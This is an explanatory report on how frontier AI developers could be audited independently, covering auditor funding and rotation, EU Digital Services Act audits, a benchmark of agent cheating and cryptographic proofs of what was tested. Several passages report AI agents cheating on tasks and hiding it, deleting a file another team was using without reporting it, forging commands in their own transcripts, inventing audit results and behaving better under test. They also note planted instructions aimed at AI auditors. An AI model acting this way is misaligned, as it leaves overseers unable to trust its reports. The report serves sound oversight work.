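In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues called for urgent research, with progress by the end of the year, into ways of paying AI auditors that don't make them depend on the companies they audit. One model is the PCAOB, which gets most of its budget from a compulsory fee on listed companies. A similar levy on AI developers could pay auditors from a common pool. At the earlier estimate of about $1 million for an AAL-2 audit, auditing ten developers would cost some $10 million a year, and repeating two of the audits in full would add $2 million. Even if audits cost more than that, the total would be small compared with what frontier developers spend on computing.

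Taxpayers could fund the pool instead, but then its budget could be cut. Insurers or large customers could also pay for audits directly, as the buyers did in the factory study. They would want to hear about faults, but they might not share the results with anyone outside the arrangement, such as a hospital that uses the same system.

A pool does little if Larkmoor can still pick its auditor, so a regulator, or another body that developers can't overrule, would need to assign one. It could choose at random among firms with the right skills and no conflicts of interest, and keep the chosen firm in place for two or three years to give it time to learn how the company works. Standard contract terms would help even without a regulator. Brundage and colleagues favour them because a developer that has to offer every auditor the same access and reporting rights gains less by shopping around. The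 developer could still look for the auditor with the lowest standards.

Other fields also limit the share of an auditor's income that can come from one client, often to 10 or 15 percent. An auditor needs at least ten clients to meet a 10 percent limit, and there may not be ten frontier developers. Brundage and colleagues therefore suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or that auditors should also take on other kinds of clients.

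### Rotation, cooling-off and accreditation

Rotating auditors reduces their familiarity with the client more than their financial dependence on it. The factory study suggests that replacing the individuals on a team would help a little, and this takes less work than replacing the whole firm, because a new firm would have to learn about the developer. Experience in Gujarat suggests that rotation does little by itself if the client must approve every new auditor.

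A cooling-off period makes people wait between working for a developer and auditing it, in either order. An evaluator who hopes to work at Larkmoor next year has a reason to audit it leniently now, even if a regulator assigned the audit. But long cooling-off periods would exclude many of the people who understand these systems best. Brundage and colleagues suggest a compromise in which recent employees can do narrow technical work on an audit but can't lead it. They would also bar lead auditors from holding shares directly in the company and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs.

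ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, contains the rules for accrediting firms that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001. It adds AI-specific requirements, including what the certifier's staff must know, to ISO/IEC 17021-1, an older general standard for certifiers. The older standard forbids certifiers from selling advice on the management systems they certify. It also classes payment by the client as a threat to impartiality, but it allows such payment and requires certifiers to manage the threat.

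Accreditors visit certifiers and watch some of their audits, so they can catch incompetence and sloppy work. They are less likely to notice that a client chose a certifier for its leniency. ISO/IEC 42006 covers only the certification of management systems, so an accredited certifier may have no skill at getting a chatbot to reveal dangerous instructions.

Brundage and colleagues propose a separate accreditation programme for frontier auditors, with specialist qualifications in subjects such as biosecurity, and a body like the PCAOB to inspect their work. Among other checks, the body would give a second auditor the same access and see whether they reached the same conclusion. Of the proposed remedies, this is the closest to Gujarat's re-checks. The body would work best if it could also withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and if most of its board came from outside both the AI and the auditing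 industries, though Brundage and colleagues ask only for "significant" outside representation. Because such a body may need new laws in several countries, they want companies, donors, investors and insurers to pay for independent studies of audit quality in the meantime.

### Auditors who want rules for auditors

Some of the people calling for stricter rules would profit from them. Desai, the head of the audit firm Schellman, says the White House Accord calls for developers to bring in outside assessors but doesn't define who qualifies or what independence requires. (Illinois's 2026 law does set independence rules.) Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts, independent quality reviews and, where appropriate, accreditation. An auditor makes a similar appeal in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), which the site files under the name of another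 audit firm, A-LIGN. The summary openly states the commercial benefit, saying that a credible market protects careful auditors from "being undercut by those who don't" do the work properly.

Brundage and colleagues also have a stake in auditing, because some of them work for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which could all gain work if audits became normal. The paper doesn't represent those organisations' views.

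Cheap, careless audits do drive out good ones, as they did in Gujarat, so these arguments are worth considering. But qualification requirements can also keep out competitors. A rule that only accredited certifiers may assess frontier developers would benefit Schellman and might exclude METR, which has more experience testing those developers' most capable models. Desai's proposals would also still let developers choose and pay their assessors, the arrangement that caused the damage in Gujarat.

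### The evaluators' own ties

Non-profit evaluators such as METR avoid part of the problem, since METR says it takes no funding from frontier developers, though its investigators used free computing credits in the Hugging Face inquiry. Critics are more concerned about personal and intellectual ties. Curi reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing safety groups too close to the leading companies. One of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation after the investigation ended, according to METR. An Anthropic employee had also recently moved to METR.

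Other critics object to evaluators' links with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and in which many people fear a catastrophe from AI. An evaluator who already expects a catastrophe might exaggerate a danger at OpenAI, whereas one with friends there might play it down. METR's judgement that the risk from Anthropic's models was low, for example, is more persuasive to a relying party who thinks METR tends towards alarm than to one who thinks it is too friendly with Anthropic.

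AI companies and safety officials reply that the field has always been small and close-knit, and that former employees of developers are well suited to evaluating models. This is a fair reason to hire them, but it doesn't make their conflicts of interest harmless. Disclosing a tie lets readers take it into account, but doesn't show how much it affected the audit. A second audit by a team with a different background would be more informative, though qualified people may be hard to find.

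That shortage also limits most of the other remedies. Assigning auditors at random, rotating them and repeating their audits all require more qualified people than letting each developer keep using the firm it prefers. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academics, who often have the technical skills and might welcome the income, and letting accounting firms, security testers and specialist AI evaluators work together under one lead auditor who takes responsibility for the result.

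### The case for government inspectors

Governments could instead inspect developers directly. An inspector on a public salary has no client to lose, and a law could give inspectors the right to enter offices and demand documents that a private auditor would have to negotiate for.

The usual objection is that governments lack the staff. Raji, Xu and colleagues note in *Outsider Oversight* (2022) that public inspectors tend to respond to complaints or signs of risk because they can't visit everyone. They also give examples of public testers missing problems. The American standards agency NIST tested facial recognition software for years without measuring whether it worked equally well for different groups of people. After outside researchers exposed the problem, NIST found that some people were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified. The US Food and Drug Administration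 has relied largely on companies' own benchmarks when assessing medical AI.

Gujarat turned to private auditors partly because its board had about 20,000 plants to regulate. Frontier AI has only a few developers, so a government wouldn't need many inspectors, but it would have to hire people whom the developers can pay far more. Brundage and colleagues prefer private bodies under public oversight, partly because such bodies can offer more than a government salary. Public inspectors also answer to politicians, who may want a leading domestic company to pass. In September, Curi reported that the White House preferred to let the industry find ways to police itself.

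Under India's 2025 rules, private auditors supplement government inspectors, and the government's report prevails if the two conflict. For AI, a government with only a dozen good inspectors could have them repeat a few randomly chosen private audits each year, without warning. Before softening its report on Finch 2, Pell Ashdown would then have to consider that an inspector with no interest in pleasing Larkmoor might soon repeat its tests.

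## How verification is extended to many systems and kept current

Because qualified auditors are scarce, it helps if one audit can serve many relying parties. Suppose 200 hospitals are each choosing between the same five chatbots. If every hospital examined every chatbot, they would do 1,000 reviews, which would cost $20 million at $20,000 each, and each developer would answer much the same questions 200 times. Five shared audits could replace those reviews. At $500,000 each, which is within the estimated range for AAL-1, the audits would cost $2.5 million and go deeper than most hospitals could on their own.

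Each hospital would still have to read the reports and check that the version, settings and exclusions fit its planned use. For example, if a hospital connects Finch 2 to its patient records, Pell Ashdown has not examined the resulting system.

A shared report also spreads its mistakes to everyone who relies on it. Suppose a hospital's own review would miss a certain flaw 20 percent of the time and a specialist auditor would miss it 10 percent of the time. With separate reviews, an average of 40 of the 200 hospitals would miss the flaw. With a shared report, the average falls to 20, but there is a 10 percent chance that all 200 miss it. If the hospitals' errors are independent, the chance that any given five all miss it is about 0.03 percent, and the first hospital to find it can warn the others. An insurer that covers all 200 might prefer separate reviews, since a shared mistake could lead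 to claims from every hospital at once.

### Reports that readers can compare

Readers can compare two audits only if the auditors used the same criteria. If Larkmoor's auditor counts a half-answered request as a refusal and Tarn's auditor doesn't, a hospital can learn little from refusal rates of 98 and 91 percent about which chatbot is safer. Customers can reuse a SOC 2 report partly because accountants work from common criteria.

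The most serious AI risks have no equivalent. Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack for METR, points out that AI companies don't make standardised safety claims that outsiders could cleanly confirm or refute. Cotra (2026) adds in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether powerful systems would try to escape human control, and she worries that people talk about "auditing" as if the science were further along than it is.

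### Audits under the Digital Services Act

The European Union has tried common audits on a large scale. Its Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, among other duties, to assess and reduce "systemic risks" such as the spread of illegal content. Under Article 37, each service must also pay for an independent audit at least once a year, according to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database.

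For each obligation, the auditor reaches a conclusion of positive, positive with comments or negative. The auditor then gives an overall opinion and, if it isn't positive, must recommend specific measures. The service publishes the audit report and a separate account of what it has done in response.

These audits will soon cover ChatGPT. The European Commission designated it as a very large search engine in August 2026, along with Roblox and Reddit as very large platforms (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). All three have until the end of December to comply with the extra duties, according to Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*. Services designated in 2024 published their first audits in late 2025, so ChatGPT's first may appear in late 2027.

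### What the auditors found

The first round of Digital Services Act audits, in 2024, covered 19 services, and every report except Wikipedia's included negative conclusions, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. The second round, in 2025, covered 23 services and is the latest with a full count. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) counts 19 negative overall opinions, one positive (the pornography site Stripchat) and one positive with comments (Snapchat). Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion.

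The conclusions on individual obligations were much more favourable than the overall opinions. In 2025, 79 percent were positive, 15 percent positive with comments and 6 percent negative, compared with 72, 17 and 11 percent the year before. The overall opinions look worse because one failed obligation can make the whole opinion negative. If a service had 60 obligations and a 6 percent chance of failing each one independently, it would have about a 98 percent chance of failing at least one. Readers therefore need the list of conclusions to tell platforms apart. The most common failure in 2025 was not telling users promptly about decisions on content they had reported and how to challenge those decisions. Auditors gave a negative conclusion on this in 43 percent of reports.

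Some of the improvement between the two rounds may not be real, because KPMG's percentages cover only the obligations on which auditors reached a conclusion. If an auditor reaches a negative conclusion in the first round and none in the second, the share of negative conclusions falls even if the platform hasn't changed. KPMG also audits some of these platforms, so it is partly reporting on its own work.

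The third round was still incomplete on 1 December 2026. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, found that most companies now compare their child-protection measures with guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, which gives readers a common benchmark. Pornhub again refused to verify ages across its whole site, arguing that doing so would push people towards less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected the argument and rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running.

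### X changes its auditor

FTI had also audited X in the first round, and it was the only auditor to reach negative conclusions on how a platform managed systemic risks. X had claimed, for instance, that a separate assessment of data-related risks existed, but couldn't produce it. Albert (2025) reports in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* that X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations in this area, partly because the Commission was already investigating it and might reach a different view. X then hired BDO, which gave no conclusion on any obligation under investigation.

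X may have had other reasons for the change, and some EU audit rules require companies to rotate auditors. But of the 19 services in the first round, only X and AliExpress switched auditors, and X's audits went from critical findings to no findings.

BDO was following guidance from an industry group to which EY, Deloitte and KPMG also belong. The group argues that the Commission may hold important evidence the auditor hasn't seen. For that reason, EY withheld conclusions on 14 provisions for Facebook in the first round, and KPMG did so on six for TikTok. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, replies that the Act contains no such exemption, and that EY itself wrote that Facebook had cooperated fully. Holznagel's argument is stronger. Someone else might always know more, and an auditor can give an opinion on the evidence it has while stating that an investigation is under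 way, as FTI did in its report on X. Albert suspects that the firms fear being sued if the Commission later contradicts them. As of December 2025, the Commission had not formally addressed the practice.

The Commission makes its own findings when it enforces the Act. It fined X €120 million in December 2025 for breaking transparency rules, and has since fined AliExpress €550 million over illegal, unsafe or counterfeit goods. It also found that the marketplace Temu had breached its duty to assess risks, and gave it until 28 August 2026 to submit a plan to fix this, according to datalawgy's *DSA tracker #9*. Temu had not published its first audit report by December 2025, so the public could not compare an auditor's view of that risk assessment with the Commission's.

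### One law, different yardsticks

These auditors applied the same law using different criteria. Holznagel found that EY, when auditing Facebook, used the text of the Act as its criteria, plus Facebook's own definitions of the vague words. Their contract said that EY would not give opinions on legal interpretation. For example, the Act requires platforms to suspend people who "frequently" post clearly illegal content. Facebook's definition starts at seven violations in a year, which lead to a 24-hour block. Another platform could choose three violations, or thirty, and get the same positive conclusion. But the reports disclose many of these definitions, so readers can compare them and object.

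Holznagel also thought the auditors tested too little. EY described inspecting one submission to check that Facebook confirms receipt when someone reports illegal content. EY, KPMG and Deloitte all declined to give any assurance on the design, operation and monitoring of the platforms' algorithms, although the Act expects auditors to be able to examine them. Albert read all 19 first-round reports and concluded that, on systemic risks, auditors mostly confirmed that the right procedures and documents existed. FTI did somewhat better, running readability tests on X's terms and conditions and publishing the benchmark it used.

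In their defence, auditors say the law on systemic risk is new and open-ended, so a stricter auditor would be enforcing its own opinions. Holznagel accepts that auditors would disagree, as lower courts do, but thinks their disagreement would help settle what the law requires. That might take years, and in the meantime a platform could hire whichever auditor read the law most generously. If the Commission published more benchmarks like the ones on child protection, platforms would gain less from choosing a lenient auditor.

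### Putting every model through the same test

One organisation can also produce comparable results by testing everyone's models itself. The AI security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026, with results from 17 benchmarks and a report on each of 78 models. One benchmark measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, explains that it puts each model through 25 scenarios and repeats every variant five times. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

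Among the 20 models tested, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8 percent of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8 percent. OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest rates.

An auditor who examined only Google's Gemini 4 Neon might find that it cheats in 8.0 percent of runs, but couldn't tell whether that rate is unusual. The tracker shows that it is ten times Astra's rate and about an eighth of Gemini 3.8 Flash's. Buyers can also use the tracker to answer any developer who says this much cheating is unavoidable.

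Small differences in the ranking mean much less than large ones. In 500 runs, Astra and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol, at 1.1 percent, would differ by one or two runs, while Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash would differ by 310. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, which protects the scores but prevents readers from judging whether the scenarios are fair or resemble their own work. The tracker can't replace an audit of a company, because it tests only models.

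Measured rates of cheating also depend on how thoroughly evaluators look for it. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, reviewed 1,518 attempts by 22 models at cybersecurity tasks and found that, under ordinary instructions, 37.1 percent of the passes involved cheating. Two earlier checks on such tasks had found cheating in 0.3 percent of logs and 3.4 percent of successful attempts. The three checks covered different samples, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but differences this large suggest that the earlier checks missed a lot of cheating. Using the same detection method for every model makes a ranking fairer, but a model that hides its cheating well will still seem more honest than it is.

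### How long a finding lasts

Gray Swan's results for Google's models also show how poorly a finding about one version applies to another. Gemini 4 Hydrogen, whose entry is dated six days before Neon's, cheated in 18.6 percent of runs, more than twice Neon's rate. Configuration drift can make a finding out of date even when the model stays the same.

Annual audits go out of date quickly when systems change often. The 2025 audit report on X (2025) covers the period from 24 August 2024 to 30 June 2025, and the second round of reports appeared around the end of November. Anyone consulting it a year after publication, while waiting for the next one, would be relying on evidence at least 16 months old. If Larkmoor made a safety-relevant change to Finch 2 every 60 days on average, at random times, an annual attestation would describe the chatbot on sale for only about 60 days of the year.

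Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state the assumptions it depends on and to lapse automatically when any of them stops being true. For example, Pell Ashdown could write that its conclusion holds until Larkmoor changes the model, the filter or the list of tools. Brundage and colleagues would also combine three kinds of review.

| Review | Suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic, such as annual | Things that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture | Misses whatever changes between reviews |
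| Triggered by an event | New releases and serious incidents | Somebody has to decide what counts as an event |
| Continuous and automated | Settings and day-to-day behaviour | Finds only what the monitor measures |

Under the Digital Services Act, platforms must reassess their risks before launching a feature likely to have a "critical impact" on those risks, but deciding which launches qualify has been difficult. According to Albert, the first auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer internal policies on when to reassess, but didn't say which launches should have qualified. That left the decision with the companies, which have a reason to call a change minor if a review would delay it. An auditor could avoid this by listing the triggers in advance and getting an automatic alert whenever one occurs.

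Continuous monitoring also needs someone to follow up its alerts. If a monitor checks Finch 2 every day and has a 1 percent chance of a false alarm each time, it will raise three or four false alarms a year. A less sensitive monitor would waste less of the auditor's time but take longer to detect a real change. People working inside the company can investigate alerts that the monitoring data can't explain, which is one advantage of METR's team at Anthropic over an annual visit.

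### Software that gathers the evidence

Auditors can check this often only if software does much of the checking. A program with access to Larkmoor's systems can collect settings, access lists and test logs every night. If 400 employees left during the year, it can check when each of them lost access, whereas a human auditor might have checked a sample of 25.

But the program reads only what Larkmoor's systems contain, so a ticked box marked "test results reviewed" will pass even if the manager never opened the file. A human auditor doesn't guarantee genuine evidence either. In November 2025 the British regulator fined BDO, X's new auditor, £6.5 million for faking audit evidence over several years. Albert notes that the case had nothing to do with X.

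AI systems can also take on some of the reading and judgement. Brundage and colleagues suggest having AI summarise or analyse material too sensitive for a company to show to an outsider. Scott and Jahangir's team built a tool that lets AI assistants search the Digital Services Act reports and cite the page for each answer. They warn that the search matches exact words and can misread tables and scanned pages, so a report may cover a risk even if the assistant finds nothing about it.

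AI auditors would introduce new problems. The auditee could hide instructions to the AI auditor in the files it hands over, an attack similar to one that Gray Swan tests for. A second audit may also catch fewer additional flaws if both auditors are copies of one model. Two auditors that each miss 20 percent of flaws will both miss only 4 percent if their errors are independent, but two copies of one model may miss nearly the same flaws, so together they would still miss close to 20 percent.

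An AI auditor might also cheat on the audit itself. An agent assigned 400 files could examine 380 and invent results for the other 20, and its report might look the same as an honest one. Pell Ashdown could guard against this by having a person redo some of the files, chosen at random after the agent has finished. Redoing 30 files would give about an 80 percent chance of including at least one invented result, and redoing 55 would raise that to 95 percent.

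## Cryptographic proof of what was tested

Even if Pell Ashdown has a person redo some of the files, the hospital still has to take Pell Ashdown's word that anyone ran the tests on Finch 2. The hospital also can't tell whether the model answering its staff today is the one that was tested.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways a provider can save money without telling customers. It can switch to a smaller model when demand is high, store the weights less precisely, cut the reasoning budget, or reuse an old answer to a similar question. A customer who sees only the text can't detect this if it happens rarely. The developer may not be responsible. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) gives the example of a routing service that secretly substitutes a cheaper model.

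### Hashes, commitments and signatures

A hash is a short number that a program computes from a file of any size. Changing one of Finch 2's billions of weights would change the hash completely, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash.

A commitment fixes a value without revealing it. Larkmoor could publish the hash of Finch 2's weights today, and anyone who later received the weights could recompute the hash and confirm that they had not changed. To commit to something easy to guess, such as a whole-number score from 0 to 100, Larkmoor would have to mix in a secret random number before hashing. Otherwise a reader could hash all 101 possible scores and see which one matched.

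Larkmoor signs messages digitally with a private key that it keeps secret, and it publishes a matching public key. Anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed a message and that nobody has altered it since.

Besides these tools, the hospital needs a way to tie the hash to the model that is actually running. Pell Ashdown could print the model's hash in its report, and Larkmoor could sign a note with every answer saying that the model with this hash produced it. But the hospital doesn't have the weights, so it can't recompute the hash. As Song points out, a signed receipt also comes from the party whose cheating the customer wants to detect.

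### An audit inside a trusted execution environment

A trusted execution environment, such as the enclave in Google's double-blind trial, isolates a computation so that even the machine's operator can't read or change it. The hardware also signs a record of the software inside, using a key that is built in and meant to be impossible to extract. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed an audit around this. For Finch 2, it would go as follows:

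1. Pell Ashdown and a regulator agree on a test program and a set of questions.
2. An enclave starts up from published software and creates a new pair of encryption keys. The hardware signs a record containing hashes of the software and the new public key.
3. Larkmoor and Pell Ashdown each check the hardware maker's signature and compare the hashes with those of the published software. They then know that only this software can decrypt what they send.
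4. Larkmoor sends its encrypted weights, and Pell Ashdown sends its encrypted program and questions. Neither can read the other's files.
5. The enclave hashes the files, runs the test and produces one overall result. It publishes a signed record in a public log, linking the hash of the model, the hash of the test and the result.
6. When the hospital uses Finch 2, another enclave loads the model, compares its hash with the one in the log and stops if they differ. Each answer comes with a signed record linking the model, the question, the answer and the audit result.

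The hospital checks the signature, the hashes of the enclave's software and the log entry, without seeing the weights or the test questions. The signed records are cryptographic attestations, so they contain no opinion on whether the result is good enough. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the operator of a self-driving car could use such records in court after an accident, if the court admits them.

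The last step also makes an audit finding lapse automatically when the model changes, as Brundage and colleagues want, because changing even one weight changes the hash. But this covers only what is inside the enclave. If Larkmoor runs its filter on a separate server, it can loosen the filter without invalidating any signed record.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's enclaves with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and gave it 500 prompts from each of three standard tests. These enclaves couldn't use GPUs, the chips that normally run language models, so the model produced only about two tokens (words or pieces of words) per second, compared with 202 on a GPU. At the paper's prices, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as a GPU, $5.80 instead of $0.12 per 100,000 tokens. The paper reports a ratio of 21.7, but that is for an ordinary processor without an enclave. Schnabl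 and colleagues thought enclaves with GPUs could reduce the overhead to about five times.

Even the higher overhead would hardly matter for the audit itself. Collecting 3,000 answers of 300 tokens each from a model this small would cost Pell Ashdown about $52 instead of $1 and take nearly six days instead of 75 minutes. But Larkmoor could not serve its customers at that speed, so the hospital might get a verified test result but no verification of the answers it receives in daily use. Developers are working on this problem, and Anthropic has published an early design for servers that must prove they are trustworthy before they can read customers' data.

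The prototype also had to use a compressed model, which scored 51.4 percent on a general-knowledge exam, compared with 58.9 percent for the uncompressed model on a GPU. In an optional step of the protocol, an enclave compresses the model and signs a record of doing so. That record shows where the compressed model came from, but not that it behaves like the original. If Larkmoor sells the original, the hospital should find out which version was tested.

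### Proving a computation without revealing it

With a zero-knowledge proof, Larkmoor can show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the inputs, and the hospital doesn't have to trust a hardware maker. The method relies on random checks. Much of a language model's work consists of multiplying grids of numbers. Suppose Larkmoor claims that multiplying grid A by grid B gives grid C, and each grid has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns. Redoing the calculation in the usual way takes 64 billion multiplications. A checker can instead choose a random column of 4,000 numbers, r, and test whether

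A(Br) = Cr

This takes about 48 million multiplications. If the arithmetic uses whole numbers modulo a prime p, a false C passes with probability at most 1/p, which is about one in two billion for primes of the size many of these systems use. Larkmoor has to commit to the grids before it learns r, because otherwise it could construct a false C that passes. A full proof applies similar checks to every step of the model's computation and masks the values it discloses so that they reveal nothing about the weights.

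*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) applied such proofs to auditing, in a system called ZkAudit. The developer first publishes hashes of its training data and weights, and proves that training on that data produced those weights. An auditor can then ask the developer to compute a function of the data and weights, such as the number of training documents that match a list of nerve-agent recipes. The developer returns the answer with a second proof, which includes the hash of the weights so that the developer can't train one model and answer questions about another. The auditor learns the answer and the model's architecture, but nothing else about the weights or data.

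Training is harder to prove because it is long, often partly random and, as *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes, orders of magnitude more complex than producing an answer. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a newer system that handles language models of up to 13 billion parameters. For the largest, the system took about 131 seconds to prove the work it covers on a 512-token sample, plus the time needed to commit to the weights. At that rate, proving a trillion tokens of training one sample at a time would take about 8,000 years, so an auditor could only spot-check the training.

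### How large a model a proof can cover

Proofs of a model's answers have become practical for much larger models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM, a 2024 system, taking 388 seconds to prove one inference by a model with 7 billion parameters. In April 2026, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* still called such proofs "computationally prohibitive" for models with tens of billions of parameters. By November, two systems had handled models of that size or larger. Solberg (2026) describes one in *Sable*. The other is Anthropic's FlashProve, which is open source, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*.

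| | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 32 billion parameters | 401 billion parameters, of which each token uses 16 billion |
| Speed on one GPU | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds | About 111 tokens per second |
| Proving time compared with running the model | 41 to 50 times | 71 to 93 times, on a different baseline |
| Size of a proof | 135 MiB for 4,096 tokens | About 19 MB |
| What it proves | The whole reply | By default, one token |
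| Hides the weights | No | Yes |

Each Sable proof reveals a little about the model's weights, and about 19,000 proofs would be enough to reconstruct them. Solberg therefore intends Sable for models whose weights are already public. The proofs are also large, so Solberg intends them for verifiers, such as auditors, who can handle that size.

Both systems produce proofs for a whole-number version of the model. Companies normally run models in floating-point arithmetic, where rounding varies slightly with the software and with how many requests the machine handles at once. For the proof to cover what customers receive, Larkmoor would have to serve them the whole-number version. In Solberg's tests, that version scored 1.4 percentage points lower than the original on a standard exam, and its most likely next token differed from the original's in 13.7 percent of positions. Pell Ashdown would need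 to test the whole-number version, because it might not refuse the same requests as the original.

Song's system proves only random samples of the work and allows for rounding differences, so a company can keep its usual arithmetic. Song discloses that, with the default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every reply and still pass. A customer could insist on a limit of 10 percent, which would take roughly 6.6 times as much proving work. A hospital would need to know the limit, just as it needs to know an auditor's materiality threshold.

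The proofs needed for an audit are already inexpensive. Solberg estimates that proving a request of 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents, so proving 3,000 requests would cost less than $200 and occupy one GPU for about three days. Generating proofs for every customer's conversation would increase Larkmoor's computing costs more than fortyfold, but the hospital could save its answers and later demand proofs for a random 300. If Larkmoor had sent 1 percent of the questions to a cheaper model, the sample would have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. Larkmoor couldn't produce a valid proof for that answer unless the audited model would have given the same answer.

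*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full zero-knowledge proofs for on-demand audits whose evidence people may want to recheck later, sampling for heavy continuous traffic, and enclaves where everyone is willing to trust the hardware.

### Grading the evidence

Most audit evidence today has neither kind of protection. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) grades the evidence in audits of AI agents by the tampering it can withstand.

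| Grade | Evidence | Tampering that can go undetected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent's own account | Changes by anyone, including the agent |
| 1 | Logs that the provider controls | Changes by the operator, host or provider |
| 2 | Signed records in a log that outsiders witness | False records that the provider creates before entering them in the log |
| 3 | Records from an enclave, or with a proof of the computation | A compromise of the enclave or of the hardware maker's signing keys |

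For grade 2, the provider computes a single hash that covers the whole log, and outsiders keep copies of that hash. If Larkmoor later deletes a transcript, the log's hash will no longer match their copies. But Larkmoor could invent a transcript and enter it immediately, and the hash would not reveal the fake. At grade 3, the record comes from inside the enclave, so Larkmoor could fake a record only by breaking the enclave or obtaining a signing key.

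An auditor has to check who can alter a log before grading it. Some of the OpenAI agents that METR investigated forged the commands shown in their own transcripts, so a transcript that an agent can forge may deserve no more than grade 0, even if the provider stores it.

An audit's evidence grade is that of the weakest record its conclusion depends on. Ghanem and Al-Bander also grade the auditor's independence from the auditee (P) and how little technology the two share (S), each from 0 to 3 like the evidence (E). The overall grade is the lowest of the three:

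g = min(P, S, E)

Suppose Larkmoor pays Pell Ashdown, a separate firm, for an audit, so P is 2. Pell Ashdown uses an AI auditor built on another vendor's model and tools, so S is 2, and it reads Larkmoor's ordinary logs, so E is 1. The audit's overall grade is 1. Moving the tests into an enclave raises E to 3, but the overall grade rises only to 2 because Larkmoor still pays the auditor. If Larkmoor won't disclose what technology Finch 2 is built on, S can't exceed 1.

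Ghanem and Al-Bander argue that a company seeking an undeserved clean opinion will attack whichever protection is weakest, so strength elsewhere can't make up for it. They compared scoring rules across all 64 combinations of three grades, using a simple model that relied on assumptions about how often audits catch faults, not data from real audits. Averaging the grades overstated the assurance in 92 percent of combinations, while taking the lowest grade overstated it in 27 percent.

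The same model shows a weakness in their rule. An internal audit team with grade 3 technology and evidence gets an overall grade of 1 because P is 1. Yet that team catches and reports about 52 percent of the faults it is worst at finding, compared with 46 percent for an audit that scores 2 on all three grades. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want auditors to publish all three grades, and a relying party should ask for them.

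Unaltered evidence may still be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a company that recorded hashes of pages at 3,413 web addresses. In 74 cases its software stopped at exactly its size limit, so the hash could be correct but cover only the beginning of a page. They want each record to state whether the observation finished, what it was drawn from and what it left out. Without such a statement, a hospital could mistake a signed record of Pell Ashdown's first 500 requests for a record of all 3,000.

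### What a valid proof leaves open

A valid proof that Finch 2 refused 3,000 requests is not evidence that they were the right requests to test. Running the test inside an enclave also doesn't prevent a model from behaving better when it recognises that it is being tested.

The inputs may also be false. ZkAudit does not prevent someone from poisoning the training data before the developer commits to it. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about AI agents, which also use outside tools. Existing proofs cover only the model's calculation, so a dishonest provider could invent a tool's results. If Finch 2 looks up a drug dose for the hospital, Larkmoor could prove that the model processed the number correctly even if the number was wrong.

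A company can also leave models out of the scheme, such as an unreleased one that its researchers run on other machines. An auditor would need the company's full computing records to find it, and those are available only at AAL-3 and above.

The software that makes and checks proofs can have bugs. Anthropic has machine-checked proofs that FlashProve's protocol is sound, but according to Solberg, it has tested the programs that implement the protocol without proving them correct. A bug in the checking program could make it accept a false proof.

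Enclaves also depend on their hardware, and researchers have found several ways to attack them, including by tampering with how a computer addresses its memory. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports that NVIDIA excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from what its H100 chip protects against. An auditee that keeps the machine in its own building is well placed to attempt such an attack. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the audit on enclaves from different makers, so that each relying party can choose which maker to trust. This makes a false result harder to pass off but the weights easier to steal, because a thief needs to break only one of the enclaves.

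## What laws and agreements require of audits

None of the main laws on frontier AI requires cryptographic proof, and most don't require an audit. The exception is Illinois, which will require the largest developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. The European Union lets most developers of high-risk systems assess themselves. Six companies have promised the White House that they will hire auditors by the end of 2026.

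### Illinois's annual audit

The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first American law to require third-party audits of large AI developers. The bill passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

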